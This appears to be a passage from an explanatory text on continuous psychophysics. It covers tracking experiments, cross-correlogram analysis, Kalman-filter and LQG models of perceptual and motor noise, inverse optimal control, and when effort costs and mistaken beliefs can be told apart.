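The blob moved 60 times a second by random horizontal and vertical steps, each with a standard deviation of one pixel, or about 1.3 arcminutes. Three observers, all study authors, tried to keep a small red cursor on its center. Each completed 20 runs of 20 seconds at each blob width, for a total of 40 minutes of tracking per person.

The same observers then did a forced-choice task with the same blobs and kind of noise. They saw two blobs for 250 milliseconds each, with a gap of 100 milliseconds, and said whether the second was to the left or right of the first. Each observer made 4,860 of these judgments, 810 per blob width. The stimuli took about 49 minutes, not counting the time to answer.

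The small difference in these numbers understates how much faster tracking can be, because the experimenters deliberately collected more tracking data than they needed. Their estimates settled well before the end. Bhat, Cicchini and Burr (2018) had people track the direction of motion instead of a position, and report that the technique can estimate a threshold in as little as a minute.

### How to read a cross-correlogram

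A cross-correlogram shows how strongly the cursor's movement correlates with the target's earlier movement, over a range of delays. Researchers use velocities instead of positions because each of the target's steps is independent of the others. If the cursor's movement correlates with a step from 300 milliseconds earlier, it must be a response to that step.

Here are two made-up examples, one for a clear blob and one for a faint blob:

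| Delay (milliseconds) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear blob | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faint blob | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

For the clear blob, the correlation peaks at 0.20 at a lag of 300 milliseconds. It is at least half that high between 200 and 400 milliseconds, so the width is 200 milliseconds. For the faint blob, the peak is 0.10, the lag is 500 milliseconds and the width is 400 milliseconds. This person responds later to the faint blob and spreads the response to each step over a longer time.

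The correlations are low even for good tracking, because the cursor's velocity at any moment mixes responses to many steps. Even without noise, a cursor that weighted 12 steps (200 milliseconds of movement) equally would have a correlation of only 0.29 with each of them.

For all three of Bonnen's observers, the peak became lower, later and broader as the blob became wider. The peak's height, timing and width were so strongly correlated that it hardly mattered which one the researcher used. In one observer's data, the correlations ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 in absolute value.

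### A Kalman filter with the observations missing

The height of a correlogram isn't in the same units as a forced-choice threshold, so Bonnen also fitted a Kalman filter to the tracking data. A Kalman filter normally takes noisy observations and estimates where the target is. Here, the researcher knows the target's position and treats the cursor's position as the person's estimate, but doesn't have the person's noisy observations. As in the dot example, the filter's gain K depends only on the size of the target's steps, which the researcher knows, and on the perceptual noise r. The fit finds the r that makes the recorded cursor positions most probable, which is roughly the noise at which the filter's errors vary as much as the person's do.

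The resulting estimates correlated with the forced-choice thresholds at 0.98 or higher for each observer and were nearly proportional to them. These correlations are across six blob widths within each person, so they show that tracking can compare stimuli but not that it can compare people. The tracking estimates were also about ten times too large. A blob with a threshold of 1 arcminute in the forced-choice task gave about 10 arcminutes in the tracking task.

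Some of the gap arises because the blob stayed still for 15 frames in the forced-choice task, so observers could average over them. Perfect averaging would lower the threshold by a factor of √15, or about 3.9. To measure how much people gained from averaging, Bonnen varied how long the blob was visible. Thresholds improved only up to about 50 to 100 milliseconds, and were about twice as high for a single frame as for 15. Correcting for this gain leaves the tracking estimates about five times too large. When Bonnen compared the observers with an ideal observer, only a factor of about two remained, which Bonnen attributed to motor noise. But that comparison assumes perfect averaging over the 15 frames, which is more than people managed.

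The filter's lack of a delay probably matters as well. A person who saw the blob perfectly and followed it exactly, but 0.4 seconds late, would be 24 steps behind, and in 24 steps the blob moves about 6.5 arcminutes along each axis. A filter that responds immediately would need perceptual noise of about 32 arcminutes to make errors of that size, even though this person has none. Perceptual noise is the model's only free parameter, so its estimate includes the effects of anything the model leaves out. Straub and colleagues later reanalyzed these data with a model that includes motor noise and effort.

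The filter also doesn't easily account for the longer lag with fainter blobs. More perceptual noise lowers K, which makes the filter's response weaker and longer, but its response to a step is always largest on the next observation, so the peak of its correlogram doesn't move. Slower visual processing of faint blobs could explain the longer lag, but the model doesn't include it.

### Errors of seeing and errors of the hand

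Ambrosi, Burr and Cicchini (2022), in *Ideal observer analysis for continuous tracking experiments*, tried to find out how much of people's tracking error comes from the hand. Nine people watched a cloud of dots while a computer kept changing either the number of dots or the area they covered, and moved a mouse to cancel the changes. The experimenters used five sizes of change and rescaled the mouse so that hand movements were about the same size in all five conditions. A forced-choice task with one-second clips made the same way measured how well each person could see the changes.

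People who discriminated better in the forced-choice task had higher peaks in their correlograms, with a correlation of −0.75 between peak and threshold. Correlogram width was only weakly related to threshold, and lag showed no clear relationship to it, so lag may not be a good measure of how precisely someone sees.

Ambrosi and colleagues then built a simulated observer for each participant. It reacted to each change with the participant's typical movement, but mistook increases for decreases as often as the participant's forced-choice results predicted. Most participants tracked worse than their simulated counterparts. Adding motor noise to the simulation made a large difference when the changes were easy to see, but almost none when they were hard to see, where misperceived changes already caused most of the errors. Adding perceptual noise lowered performance even when the changes were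 hard to see. The simulation needed both kinds of noise to match the participants.

A researcher can therefore learn something about the two kinds of noise by varying visibility, much as adding a second noise level helped separate prior from cost in the single-judgment experiments. The result also suggests that people perceive changes less precisely while tracking than in a forced-choice task, where they have time to think. If so, part of the gap between the two methods would reflect a real difference in perception, which a better model of the hand wouldn't remove.

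### Comparisons in which the hand stays the same

Another way to account for the hand's contribution to tracking errors is to compare conditions that make the same demands on it. In experiments first published in 2017, Bonnen had three people use a finger to follow a target that wandered in three dimensions on a stereoscopic display. They tracked movement toward and away from them worse than sideways or vertical movement, with lower, later and broader peaks in the correlogram.

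Some of this difference was due to geometry. At the viewing distance of 85 centimeters, movement in depth shifts the retinal images only about 8 percent as much as an equal sideways movement. But when the experimenters made the sideways steps smaller, the peak became lower and the lag hardly changed, as the Kalman filter predicts. Depth tracking still had a longer lag even when the retinal movements were the same size.

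The next experiments tested the role of hand movement. Following the target in depth takes larger finger movements for the same change on the retina, and correcting for this removed most of the remaining difference in peak height but not the lag. A test in which people moved the cursor vertically by moving their finger forward and back showed that the direction of finger movement didn't explain the lag either. Finally, the experimenters used a target that people could see only by comparing the images in their two eyes. People tracked this target sideways about as slowly as they tracked targets in depth, so the extra delay seems to come from the time needed to combine the two images. *A comparative analysis of perceptual noise in lateral and depth motion* (2025) applied the Kalman filter to eye movements and also found greater uncertainty about position in depth.

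The same approach can measure very small delays. The visual system takes slightly longer to process a dim image than a bright one, so if one eye's image is dimmer, a moving object can appear to be at the wrong distance. For instance, if one eye's signal lags by 5 milliseconds and the object moves sideways at 20 degrees per second, the object's position in the two eyes' signals differs by 0.1 degrees. At a distance of one meter, this shifts the object's apparent depth by almost 3 centimeters.

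Burge and Cormack had people track a target while varying how bright it was in each eye. They found that millisecond timing differences between the eyes still appeared in people's hand movements, even though the hand responds far more slowly. The hand's delay is common to both conditions, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Researchers can also locate the peak of a smooth curve based on thousands of samples to within much less than one video frame. Burge and Cormack (2024) argue that forced-choice methods could in principle recover the time course of visual processing too, but are often too slow to be practical. Barnett, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal dynamics of human color processing measured using a continuous tracking task*, have since used the tracking lag to study how quickly people process color.

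### Monkeys, children and patients

Tracking is especially useful with participants who can't follow complicated instructions or sit through hundreds of trials. Knöll, Pillow and Huk (2018), in *Lawful tracking of visual motion in humans, macaques, and marmosets*, showed one person, two macaques and one marmoset a field of dots that streamed out of or into a single point. The point wandered at random, and all four followed it with their eyes. The human and the macaques made most of their quick eye movements toward the point even when the dots streamed inward, which is evidence that they were following the point and not just reacting to the motion.

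Their gaze depended mostly on where the point had been 100 to 500 milliseconds earlier. Knöll and colleagues could detect this pattern after 30 seconds of data and had most of the detail after 5 to 10 minutes. A macaque that had never seen the display understood the task within minutes, and its accuracy leveled off after about 100 minutes, far less training than conventional tasks require. The marmoset needed an easier version of the task.

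Bonnen mentions informal tests in which children as young as five enjoyed a game-like version of the task and asked for more turns. A 2023 Vision Sciences Society symposium, *Continuous psychophysics*, included work with infants and young children. *Precision and temporal dynamics in heading perception assessed by continuous psychophysics* (2024) found that four 90-second runs were enough for reliable estimates for each of 30 untrained adults.

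Clinical uses are at an earlier stage. Pisu, Koselevs and colleagues report a pilot in patients with retinal disease in *Continuous psychophysics in the clinic* (2026). They argue that standard eye tests are either quick but narrow, or informative but slow and tiring. *Measuring spatial and temporal properties of visual crowding using continuous psychophysics* (2025) applies tracking to crowding, the difficulty of recognizing things in clutter, which tends to be worse in people with amblyopia, dyslexia or glaucoma. The usual crowding tests need a series of trials at each distance between the target and its neighbors.

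The largest planned use is in psychotherapy. Hermann, Benke and colleagues (2024), in *Study protocol TransTAM*, intend to follow at least 200 patients with anxiety, depression and related disorders through therapy to find out what predicts improvement. One of their many measures is continuous psychophysics, which needs only a few minutes of data from each patient. Earlier research linked depression to a higher subjective cost of effort and anxiety to less variable movement, so they plan to estimate such quantities with inverse optimal control.

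The effect of the hand and eye muscles on tracking is also harder to ignore in patients. *Eye Movement Evaluation in Multiple Sclerosis and Parkinson's Disease* describes a test in which patients follow a blob with their gaze for a total of four minutes. A patient with Parkinson's disease may follow it poorly because of trouble seeing it or trouble moving their eyes, and a low peak in the correlogram could result from either. In *Continuous psychophysics differentiates visual and motor performance across motor domains*, Pisu, Yildiran and colleagues (2025) cover both eye and mouse movements and conclude that tracking can distinguish visual from motor problems.

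### Less control over what people see and do

In a forced-choice task, the experimenter controls what appears and when, an unsteady hand hardly affects a key press, and treating the trials as independent keeps the statistics simple. Tracking loses most of these advantages. Falconbridge, Stamps and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous psychophysics for two-variable experiments; A new “Bayesian participant” approach*, point out that the stimulus has to keep changing unpredictably and people have to respond on a continuous scale, both of which add variability that separate trials don't have. They recommend tracking for quickly mapping how one clearly visible stimulus affects the perception of another, such as how a moving background changes the apparent direction of a target.

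A constant bias also doesn't affect a correlogram based on velocities. Someone who always pointed two degrees to the left of the target would have the same correlogram as someone who pointed straight at it. Biases that reveal a prior in single judgments may therefore not show up in this analysis, although they remain in the recorded positions.

*Benchmarking performance metrics for continuous psychophysics across oculomotor and hand motor tracking* (2026) criticizes the standard measures more generally. Lag, peak and width all reflect motor and cognitive factors as well as perception, and they are so strongly correlated that they are of limited use as separate descriptions. Bonnen had considered these correlations convenient, because any of the three measures would do for ranking stimuli, but they make it harder to tell why a person tracks badly. The visual contribution to performance also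 has more than one source, because people have to see their own cursor as well as the target. Straub, Maninger and Rothkopf (2024), in *Visual uncertainty about target and cursor in a continuous psychophysics task*, found that uncertainty about the cursor affects tracking differently from uncertainty about the target.

Some researchers consider the loss of control worthwhile. *Beyond trial-based paradigms* (2018) argues that natural behavior rarely comes in separate pieces, and that modern statistics can handle data without such divisions. Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025), in *Computational elements of natural vision*, suggest keeping as much control as possible by designing laboratory tasks that have the sequential structure of natural behavior but still let the experimenter set the probabilities. In their view, a model of a single decision can't describe such tasks, because each action changes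 what the person believes and how close they are to their goal.

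## The likelihood of a trajectory under a linear-quadratic-Gaussian agent

Bonnen's Kalman filter can treat the cursor as a direct readout of the person's estimate only because it doesn't model the hand. Once a model includes motor noise and effort, the researcher can't read the estimate from the cursor and has to average over every estimate the person might have had. For an LQG agent, a computer can calculate this average exactly, and quickly enough to try thousands of candidate parameter values. Straub and Rothkopf (2022) derived the calculation in the paper that supplied the LQG equations for the dot example.

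### Solving the agent's problem first

As a reminder, those equations are xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ₋₁ + V εₜ and yₜ = C xₜ + W ηₜ, with a cost of xᵀQx + uᵀRu per step. For every candidate θ, the researcher first works out what the agent would do, which means finding the Kalman gain K and the control weights L:

K = P Cᵀ (C P Cᵀ + W Wᵀ)⁻¹, with P ← A (P − K C P) Aᵀ + V Vᵀ

L = (R + Bᵀ S B)⁻¹ Bᵀ S A, with S ← Aᵀ S (A − B L) + Q

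The arrows mean that the computer repeatedly replaces the old matrix with the new one. P is the covariance that the agent expects its prediction errors to have, and the computer updates it forward in time. S describes the cost that a deviation will add from now on, so the computer updates it backward from the end of the task. For a one-dimensional dot, P and S settle at values that solve the equations from the first examples, P² − q²P − q²r² = 0 and S² − S − c = 0. Straub and Rothkopf found that both gains settle within a few frames, while their trials lasted about a thousand, so they used the settled values throughout.

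### Why the recorded positions are not enough

The researcher records x, the positions of the target and the cursor. The next frame depends on x and on the agent's action, which depends on the agent's estimate x̂. That estimate depends on everything the agent has seen so far, so the recorded states alone are not Markovian.

Take the dot with steps of 1 and an agent with perceptual noise of 2, so that K is 0.39. Movement still has no effort cost, but the hand now has motor noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent sees its own cursor perfectly and aims it at its current estimate of the dot, and the cursor arrives one frame later with an error of about 1. Suppose the dot and the cursor are both at 10. If the dot has hovered there for a while, the best prediction for the next cursor position is 10. But if the dot hovered around 8 and has only just jumped to 10, the agent's estimate probably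 still lags behind, and the cursor is at 10 partly by chance. The best prediction is then about 9.3, even though the current frame is the same.

The solution is to follow the state and the agent's estimate together. Substituting u = −L x̂ into the dynamics and the observation into the Kalman filter gives

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ − B L x̂ₜ₋₁ + V εₜ

x̂ₜ = K C A xₜ₋₁ + (A − B L − K C A) x̂ₜ₋₁ + K C V εₜ + K W ηₜ

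The agent's observation y no longer appears in these equations, only its noise η. If we stack x and x̂ into one vector z, the two equations become zₜ = F zₜ₋₁ + G ωₜ, where ω contains all the noise. The next z depends only on the current one, so the stacked system is Markovian. Straub and Rothkopf took this idea from a method for planning robot movements, which predicts, before the robot has made any measurements, both its future position and its future estimate of that position.

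### Propagate, marginalize, condition

The stacked system is linear and Gaussian, so the researcher's distribution over z is always Gaussian too. After recording frame t − 1, the researcher knows the state exactly and has a Gaussian distribution over the agent's estimate, with mean m and covariance M. Belief tracking here means keeping this distribution up to date.

The researcher first propagates this knowledge one frame ahead. The stacked vector then has mean μ = F (xₜ₋₁, m) and covariance Σ = F M₀ Fᵀ + G Gᵀ, where M₀ contains M in the block for the agent's estimate and zeros elsewhere.

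The next step is to marginalize out the agent's estimate, which for a Gaussian means deleting the estimate's rows and columns. This leaves a prediction of the next recorded state, with mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁₁. Its density at the state the researcher recorded is the factor p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, θ) that this frame contributes to the trajectory likelihood.

Finally, the researcher conditions on the recorded state to update the distribution over the agent's estimate. With the index 2 for the block that belongs to the estimate, the update is

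m = μ₂ + Σ₂₁ Σ₁₁⁻¹ (xₜ − μ₁)

M = Σ₂₂ − Σ₂₁ Σ₁₁⁻¹ Σ₁₂

These steps repeat for the next frame. The trajectory likelihood is the product of the contributions from all frames, although in practice the program adds their logarithms. The researcher is in effect running a second Kalman filter, which treats the agent's movement as noisy evidence about the agent's hidden estimate.

In one frame of the dot example, suppose the researcher expects the agent's estimate to be 10, with a variance of 0.77, the value it settles at after a few frames. Motor noise adds 1, so the researcher expects the cursor at 10 with a variance of 1.77. The cursor lands at 11.5, where the density is 0.16, and this is the frame's contribution to the likelihood. The gap of 1.5 probably comes partly from motor noise and partly from the agent's estimate differing from 10. The estimate's share is 0.77/1.77, or 44 percent, so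 the researcher moves their guess about the estimate from 10 to 10.65. If the dot is now at 12, the agent's next estimate should be about 0.61 × 10.65 + 0.39 × 12 = 11.18, which is also the predicted next cursor position.

After each update, the researcher knows the agent's estimate to within about 0.66, a margin smaller than the agent's typical error of 1.25 about the dot.

### Where a mistaken model enters

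An agent with a wrong subjective model uses its own matrices, Aˢ, Bˢ, Cˢ and Vˢ, to compute K and L and to predict what will happen next. The real target keeps following A and V. The stacked equations are then

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ − B L x̂ₜ₋₁ + V εₜ

x̂ₜ = K C A xₜ₋₁ + (Aˢ − Bˢ L − K Cˢ Aˢ) x̂ₜ₋₁ + K C V εₜ + K W ηₜ

The first line has the same form as before, because an agent's beliefs can only affect the world through its actions. In the second line, the true matrices appear in the terms for what the agent observes of the real target, and the subjective ones appear in the terms for what it predicts. The second line holds only if the agent is right about how its actions change what it sees, as it is in Straub and Rothkopf's tracking models. Otherwise the second line needs another term, K (CˢBˢ − C B) L x̂ₜ₋₁. The rest of the procedure doesn't change.

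A second candidate shows how the data distinguish one subjective model from another. This agent assumes that the dot takes steps of 2 and therefore has a gain of 0.62. Starting from the same guess of 10 and the same recorded positions, the researcher would expect its next cursor position to be 11.59 with a standard deviation of 1.62, compared with 11.18 and 1.33 for the agent with the right model. If the cursor lands at 11.2, the density is 0.24 under the second candidate and 0.30 under the right one. For a person who has the right model, the average frame favors the right candidate by a factor of only about 1.06, but these factors multiply to about 10²⁹ over the 1,200 frames of a 20-second run.

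That number is too optimistic for real people. It rests on the assumption that noise is independent from one frame to the next, but errors of the eye and hand surely last longer than a sixtieth of a second. Straub and Rothkopf acknowledge this simplification, which is common in models of perception and movement, and say they know of no easy way to avoid it in the LQG framework.

### Four models of a person tracking a target

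Straub and Rothkopf compare four models, each of which adds something to the one before.

| Model | What the agent estimates | What the agent minimizes | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | Target position | Estimation error only | σ |
| Optimal actor | Target and cursor positions | Squared distance between them | σ, σₚ, σₘ |
| Bounded actor | Target and cursor positions | Squared distance plus effort | σ, σₚ, σₘ, c |
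| Subjective actor | Target and cursor positions, target velocity | Squared distance plus effort | σ, σₚ, σₘ, c, σₛ, σᵥ |

Here σ is the perceptual noise for the target, σₚ the perceptual noise for the person's own cursor, σₘ the motor noise, and c the effort cost. The last two parameters describe what the subjective actor assumes about the target:

positionₜ₊₁ = positionₜ + velocityₜ dt + σₛ εₜ

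velocityₜ₊₁ = velocityₜ + σᵥ ξₜ

The real target had no lasting velocity. An agent with a large σᵥ mistakes a few steps in the same direction for a movement that will continue, so it overshoots the target and has to come back.

If σᵥ is zero and σₛ is the true step size, the subjective actor becomes the bounded actor, and if c is also zero, it becomes the optimal actor. So the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance whether effort matters, because if it doesn't influence a person's movements, the estimate of c should be close to zero. The Kalman filter corresponds to an optimal actor with no motor noise and a perfect view of the cursor, except that the filter's cursor responds one frame sooner.

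All four agents know how noisy their own senses are, as in Kwon and colleagues' method, and the three actors also know how noisy their own movements are. None of the agents has a reaction time, so Straub and Rothkopf shifted the recorded mouse movements by 12 frames (200 milliseconds) before fitting. They found that including the target's last 12 positions in the state instead made no appreciable difference.

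### Choosing parameters and models

Straub and Rothkopf compute p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) p(θ), which shows how uncertain the parameters are, unlike a single best-fitting θ. Here p(θ) describes which values the researcher considers plausible before seeing the data. For perceptual noise, motor noise and effort, they chose distributions that are highest at zero and fall off slowly, so that a parameter can be zero or quite large. They then simulated tracking with parameters drawn from these distributions to check that it looked realistic. They sample θ with a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method also used to fit the bean bag throws. It needs the gradient of the trajectory likelihood with respect to every parameter, which automatic differentiation software can compute through the entire loop over frames.

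A model with more parameters nearly always fits the recorded data better, so comparing the fits directly would favor the subjective actor. Straub and Rothkopf use the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a model would predict new data from the same person:

WAIC = Σᵢ log(mean of p(xᵢ | θ)) − Σᵢ variance of log p(xᵢ | θ)

Each xᵢ is a complete trial, because the frames within a trial depend on each other. The mean and the variance are over the sampled values of θ. (The published formula has a plus sign before the second sum, but the standard form subtracts it.) The first sum measures how probable the data are under the model. The second penalizes flexibility, since the probability of a trial varies a lot between samples if the model has parameters that the data don't constrain.

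When the data determine the parameters well, the penalty is roughly the number of free parameters. The subjective actor has five more than the Kalman filter, so it has to raise the total log probability by about five to offset its larger penalty. In a single run of 1,200 frames, that means making the average frame 0.4 percent more probable. Tracking data can therefore easily justify a complicated model, and the subjective actor scored better for most of the people and animals whose tracking Straub and Rothkopf analyzed.

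They concede that assuming independent noise may inflate WAIC, but see no reason why this would favor one model over another. That may be a little optimistic, because a model with an extra velocity could perhaps mimic errors that last for several frames, even if the person has no mistaken belief about the target. WAIC also can't show that the right model is missing from the list.

### Noise that grows with the movement

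LQG models dominate research on movement control, but Berret and Jean (2026) describe them as limiting in *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems*. One limit is that the noise in these models has a constant size, while people's errors grow with the stimulus and the motor command. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021) extended the trajectory likelihood to noise that grows in this way in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*.

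Suppose that a person has to close a gap g with one movement u, and that motor noise has a standard deviation of κ times the size of the movement. The expected cost is

(g − u)² + κ²u² + cu²

and the best movement is u = g/(1 + c + κ²). Motor noise has exactly the same effect as effort here. With κ = 0.5 and no effort cost at all, the person should aim to cover only 80 percent of the gap, and a researcher who assumed constant motor noise would conclude that they have an effort cost of 0.25.

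In longer tasks, noise of this kind also breaks the separation principle. A large movement leaves the agent less certain about where its hand is, so the agent should rely more on its senses afterwards, which means that K depends on L. The dependence also runs the other way, because the uncertainty that a movement creates is more harmful if the agent's filter is slow to correct it. In the solution that Todorov developed in 2005, the control weights are

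L = (R + Bᵀ S B + Σᵢ Mᵢᵀ (S + Sᵉ) Mᵢ)⁻¹ Bᵀ S A

where the matrices Mᵢ describe how motor noise grows with each part of the action, and Sᵉ is the future cost of errors in the agent's estimate. The new term sits right next to R, just as κ² sits next to c in the simple example. Since Sᵉ depends on K, nobody can compute L first. Todorov's method starts with a guess for K, computes L backward from the end of the movement, uses this L to compute a new K forward from the start, and repeats both passes until they settle. The result is only approximately optimal, so the "optimal" agent in these models is already an approximation.

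The size of the motor noise depends on the agent's estimate, which the researcher knows only as a Gaussian distribution. Multiplying one Gaussian variable by another doesn't give a Gaussian, so the recursion is no longer exact after one frame. Schultheis and colleagues therefore replace the true distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, an approximation called moment matching. If the agent moves by L times its estimate of the gap, and the researcher's distribution over that estimate has mean m and variance M, the motor noise contributes a variance of κ²L²(m² + M). With κ = 0.1, L = 0.5 and M = 1, the standard deviation of this noise is about 0.5 when m is 10 but only 0.11 when m is 2.

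The approximation seems to be very good for reaching movements. Schultheis and colleagues simulated 10,000 reaches and compared their distribution with the approximate one. The divergence between the two, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.0016. A model with constant noise of the same average size makes the early part of the reach far too variable, and its divergence was 6.05.

### Recovering what a reach costs

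To test the method, Schultheis and colleagues simulated a hand moving along a line to a target, with motor noise that grows with the command. The agent minimized the hand's squared distance from the target at the end of the movement, plus penalties for final velocity, final force and effort along the way. The unknown parameters were the weights on these three penalties. The distance term needs no separate weight, because multiplying every term by the same positive number doesn't change what the agent does.

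From 100 simulated reaches, the method recovered the logarithms of the three weights with a typical error of 0.027. The ordinary LQG likelihood, which ignores the growing noise, gave an error of 1.766. A stronger baseline that used constant noise of the right average size had an error of 0.702, but a researcher wouldn't know that size in a real experiment. If these are natural logarithms, the errors correspond to about 3 percent, a factor of almost 6 and a factor of about 2, respectively.

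Motion capture often records only positions. Schultheis and colleagues handle this by adding the researcher's own noisy measurement to the stacked system, so that the real velocity and force also become hidden quantities. The method still tracked the simulated agent's beliefs about its position, velocity and acceleration quite accurately. The estimates of the effort weight were only a little worse than before, with an error of 0.040, but the errors for the velocity and force weights rose to 0.11 and 0.26. Reaches simulated with these less accurate weights looked almost the same as the originals, so the positions probably don't contain enough information to estimate the weights better.

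They also fitted the model to recorded reaches by a rhesus monkey, which had to move its hand from a central point to a target and hold it there for a reward. They used only the horizontal part of the reaches to the right. Simulations with the fitted costs closely resembled the real movements and gave smooth curves for velocity and acceleration, which the recordings didn't include. Nobody knows the monkey's true costs, so this result can't show whether the fitted costs are correct.

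In all these examples, Schultheis and colleagues inferred only the costs and took the dynamics and noise as given. They argue that researchers usually know the least about costs, and note that the same likelihood could in principle be used to fit the other parameters. But in the example with a single movement, any error in the assumed κ² carries over directly to the estimate of c. The estimate of the monkey's effort cost is therefore only as reliable as the assumption about its motor noise, which came from Todorov's general model of reaching and not from measurements of this monkey.

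One practical reason for fitting so few parameters is speed, because Todorov's two passes must converge again for every candidate θ. This takes up to a second for the reaching task and makes gradients inconvenient to compute. Schultheis and colleagues therefore used a gradient-free search for the single best θ instead of sampling from a distribution over θ.

### Fitting costs and noise to averages

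*Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models* (Karg, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) fits the costs and the noise together without computing a trajectory likelihood. For each candidate θ, it calculates the average movement and its variance at each moment, then looks for the θ whose averages and variances best match those of the recorded movements. The search alternates between the costs and the noise, trying a grid of values for each.

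They also proved that in the ordinary LQG case, the average of many reaches to the same target depends only on the costs, because noise affects K but not L. When motor noise grows with the command, the average depends on the noise as well. A researcher who wants to infer costs from average reaches therefore can't assume that averaging removes the effect of noise.

In a simulated reach in two dimensions, the fitted parameters reproduced the means and variances almost perfectly. The fit took about four minutes with constant noise and almost 20 hours with growing noise, partly because of Todorov's passes. With growing noise, the estimate of how strongly motor noise depends on the command was within 3 percent of the truth. The estimates of perceptual noise were very inaccurate, one of them nearly 700 times too large, and one velocity cost was almost five times too large. More data would not have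 helped, because Karg and colleagues gave their algorithm the exact means and variances. They explain that the agent's filter suppresses noisy observations, so perceptual noise has little effect on the movement.

Tracking should measure perceptual noise better, since a person can't predict where the target will go next and has to keep looking. The trajectory likelihood also uses information that Karg and colleagues discard. A hand that is slightly too far left for an entire reach can have the same variance at every moment as a hand that trembles, but only the first error persists from frame to frame. Means and variances may be enough for some engineering purposes. *Study on Human-Variability-Respecting Optimal Control Affecting Human Interaction Experience* (2024) used a two-level search of this type to fit people's costs and noise, for an automated partner that preserves the natural variability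 of their movements.

Another option is to fit the gains directly instead of deriving them from costs. *Inferring Beliefs and Control Parameters from Continuous Behavior* (2026) does this for a linear system with hidden beliefs, without assuming that the agent is optimal or has any particular cost function. It also adds noise to the agent's internal computations, and even a small amount of this noise makes the separation principle fail. The method recovered the parameters of simulated agents with errors below 5 percent. When applied to Bonnen's tracking data, it found that people's control gains fell as the target became harder to see, whereas an ordinary LQG agent's would not. Gains are harder to interpret than costs or beliefs, because a low control gain could come from a dislike of effort or from motor noise, and the method doesn't try to distinguish the two.

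### When more data lead to the right costs

An estimator is statistically consistent if it gets arbitrarily close to the truth as the data grow. Some natural methods for inferring costs are not consistent. Suppose a person sees a gap perfectly and closes 39 percent of it at each step, which is optimal for an effort cost of 4. A researcher records the movements exactly but measures the gaps with an error whose variance is a quarter of the variance of the gaps. Regressing movement on measured gap then gives a slope of 0.31 instead of 0.39. The researcher concludes that the effort cost is about 7, and becomes more confident in this wrong value as they record more movements.

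Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, cite a proof that this flaw affects a common approach, which looks for the costs under which the noisy data come closest to satisfying the conditions for optimality. Several consistent methods exist for linear-quadratic problems, and Wang and colleagues developed one for a broad class of nonlinear systems. They use the known distribution of the recording noise to correct the statistics of the data, then find the costs by convex optimization, which can't stop at a solution that is only locally best. Their earlier method, in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025), worked with noise-free recordings and excluded systems without randomness.

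These guarantees don't extend to the agents in Straub and Rothkopf's models. Wang and colleagues assume that the researcher knows the dynamics and that the cost is a weighted sum of known functions. Most importantly, they assume that the agent sees the true state, so only the researcher has to deal with noise. For an agent that acts on uncertain and possibly mistaken beliefs, the evidence that a method finds the right parameters still comes mostly from simulations.

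Consistency is also impossible when different parameters produce the same behavior. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) shows that, even when the dynamics are known, an agent's behavior over an unlimited time generally doesn't determine its state costs. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) gives a way to check whether the data determine these costs when the task has a fixed end.

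The problem gets worse if the researcher doesn't know the dynamics either. In *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations*, Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues (2025) studied agents that see their own state perfectly while the researcher has only noisy measurements of it. If the task has no end, the researcher can learn how the state evolves under the agent's control, but can't separate the dynamics from the costs. For example, one person may have an effort cost of 4 and a mouse that moves the cursor one unit per unit of push. Another may have an effort cost of 1 and a mouse that moves it half a unit. Both close 39 percent of the gap at each step, so their cursors move identically. Geadah and colleagues found that a task with a fixed end can help in general, because the agent's gain changes as the end approaches. These two people's cursors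 would still move identically in such a task, but the researcher could tell them apart by measuring how hard they push.

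## Telling perceptual noise, motor noise, effort and mistaken beliefs apart

The subjective actor has six free parameters, and tracking data can determine them only if different values lead to different tracking. Geadah and colleagues use the standard definition, under which a parameter is unidentifiable if two different values of it give the data exactly the same probability distribution. More data can't tell such values apart. This can happen easily, as two imaginary people following the dot from the first examples show.

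### Two people with the same cursor

The dot takes random steps of 1, and both agents have perceptual noise of 2. For now, they see their own cursors perfectly and have no motor noise. Agent A knows the step size and has an effort cost of 1. Agent B believes the steps are 2 and has an effort cost of 4.

Each agent's estimate x̂ moves a fraction K of the way toward the latest observation y. The cursor p then moves a fraction L of the way toward the estimate:

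x̂ₜ = x̂ₜ₋₁ + K (yₜ − x̂ₜ₋₁)

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + L (x̂ₜ − pₜ)

The effort example gave L = 1/S, where S² − S − c = 0. If we rearrange the filter equation, K turns out to be 1/S as well, where S² − S − (r/q)² = 0, r is the perceptual noise and q is the step size the agent assumes. The effort cost therefore affects L in exactly the same way as the squared ratio of noise to assumed step affects K. For Agent A, the squared ratio is 4 and the effort cost is 1. For Agent B, it's the other way round, so the two agents have each other's gains:

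| | Assumed step | Effort cost | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Agent B | 2 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

Estimation and control both act as smoothing filters here, and the order of two such filters doesn't matter. Suppose the dot jumps by 10 and stays there, with no noise. Agent A's estimate moves by 3.9 and the hand covers 62 percent of that, so the cursor moves by 2.4. Agent B's estimate moves by 6.2 and the hand covers 39 percent of that, so the cursor also moves by 2.4. Over the next three frames, both cursors reach 4.8, 6.6 and 7.9. Perceptual noise passes through the same two filters, so the cursors also jitter by the same amount.

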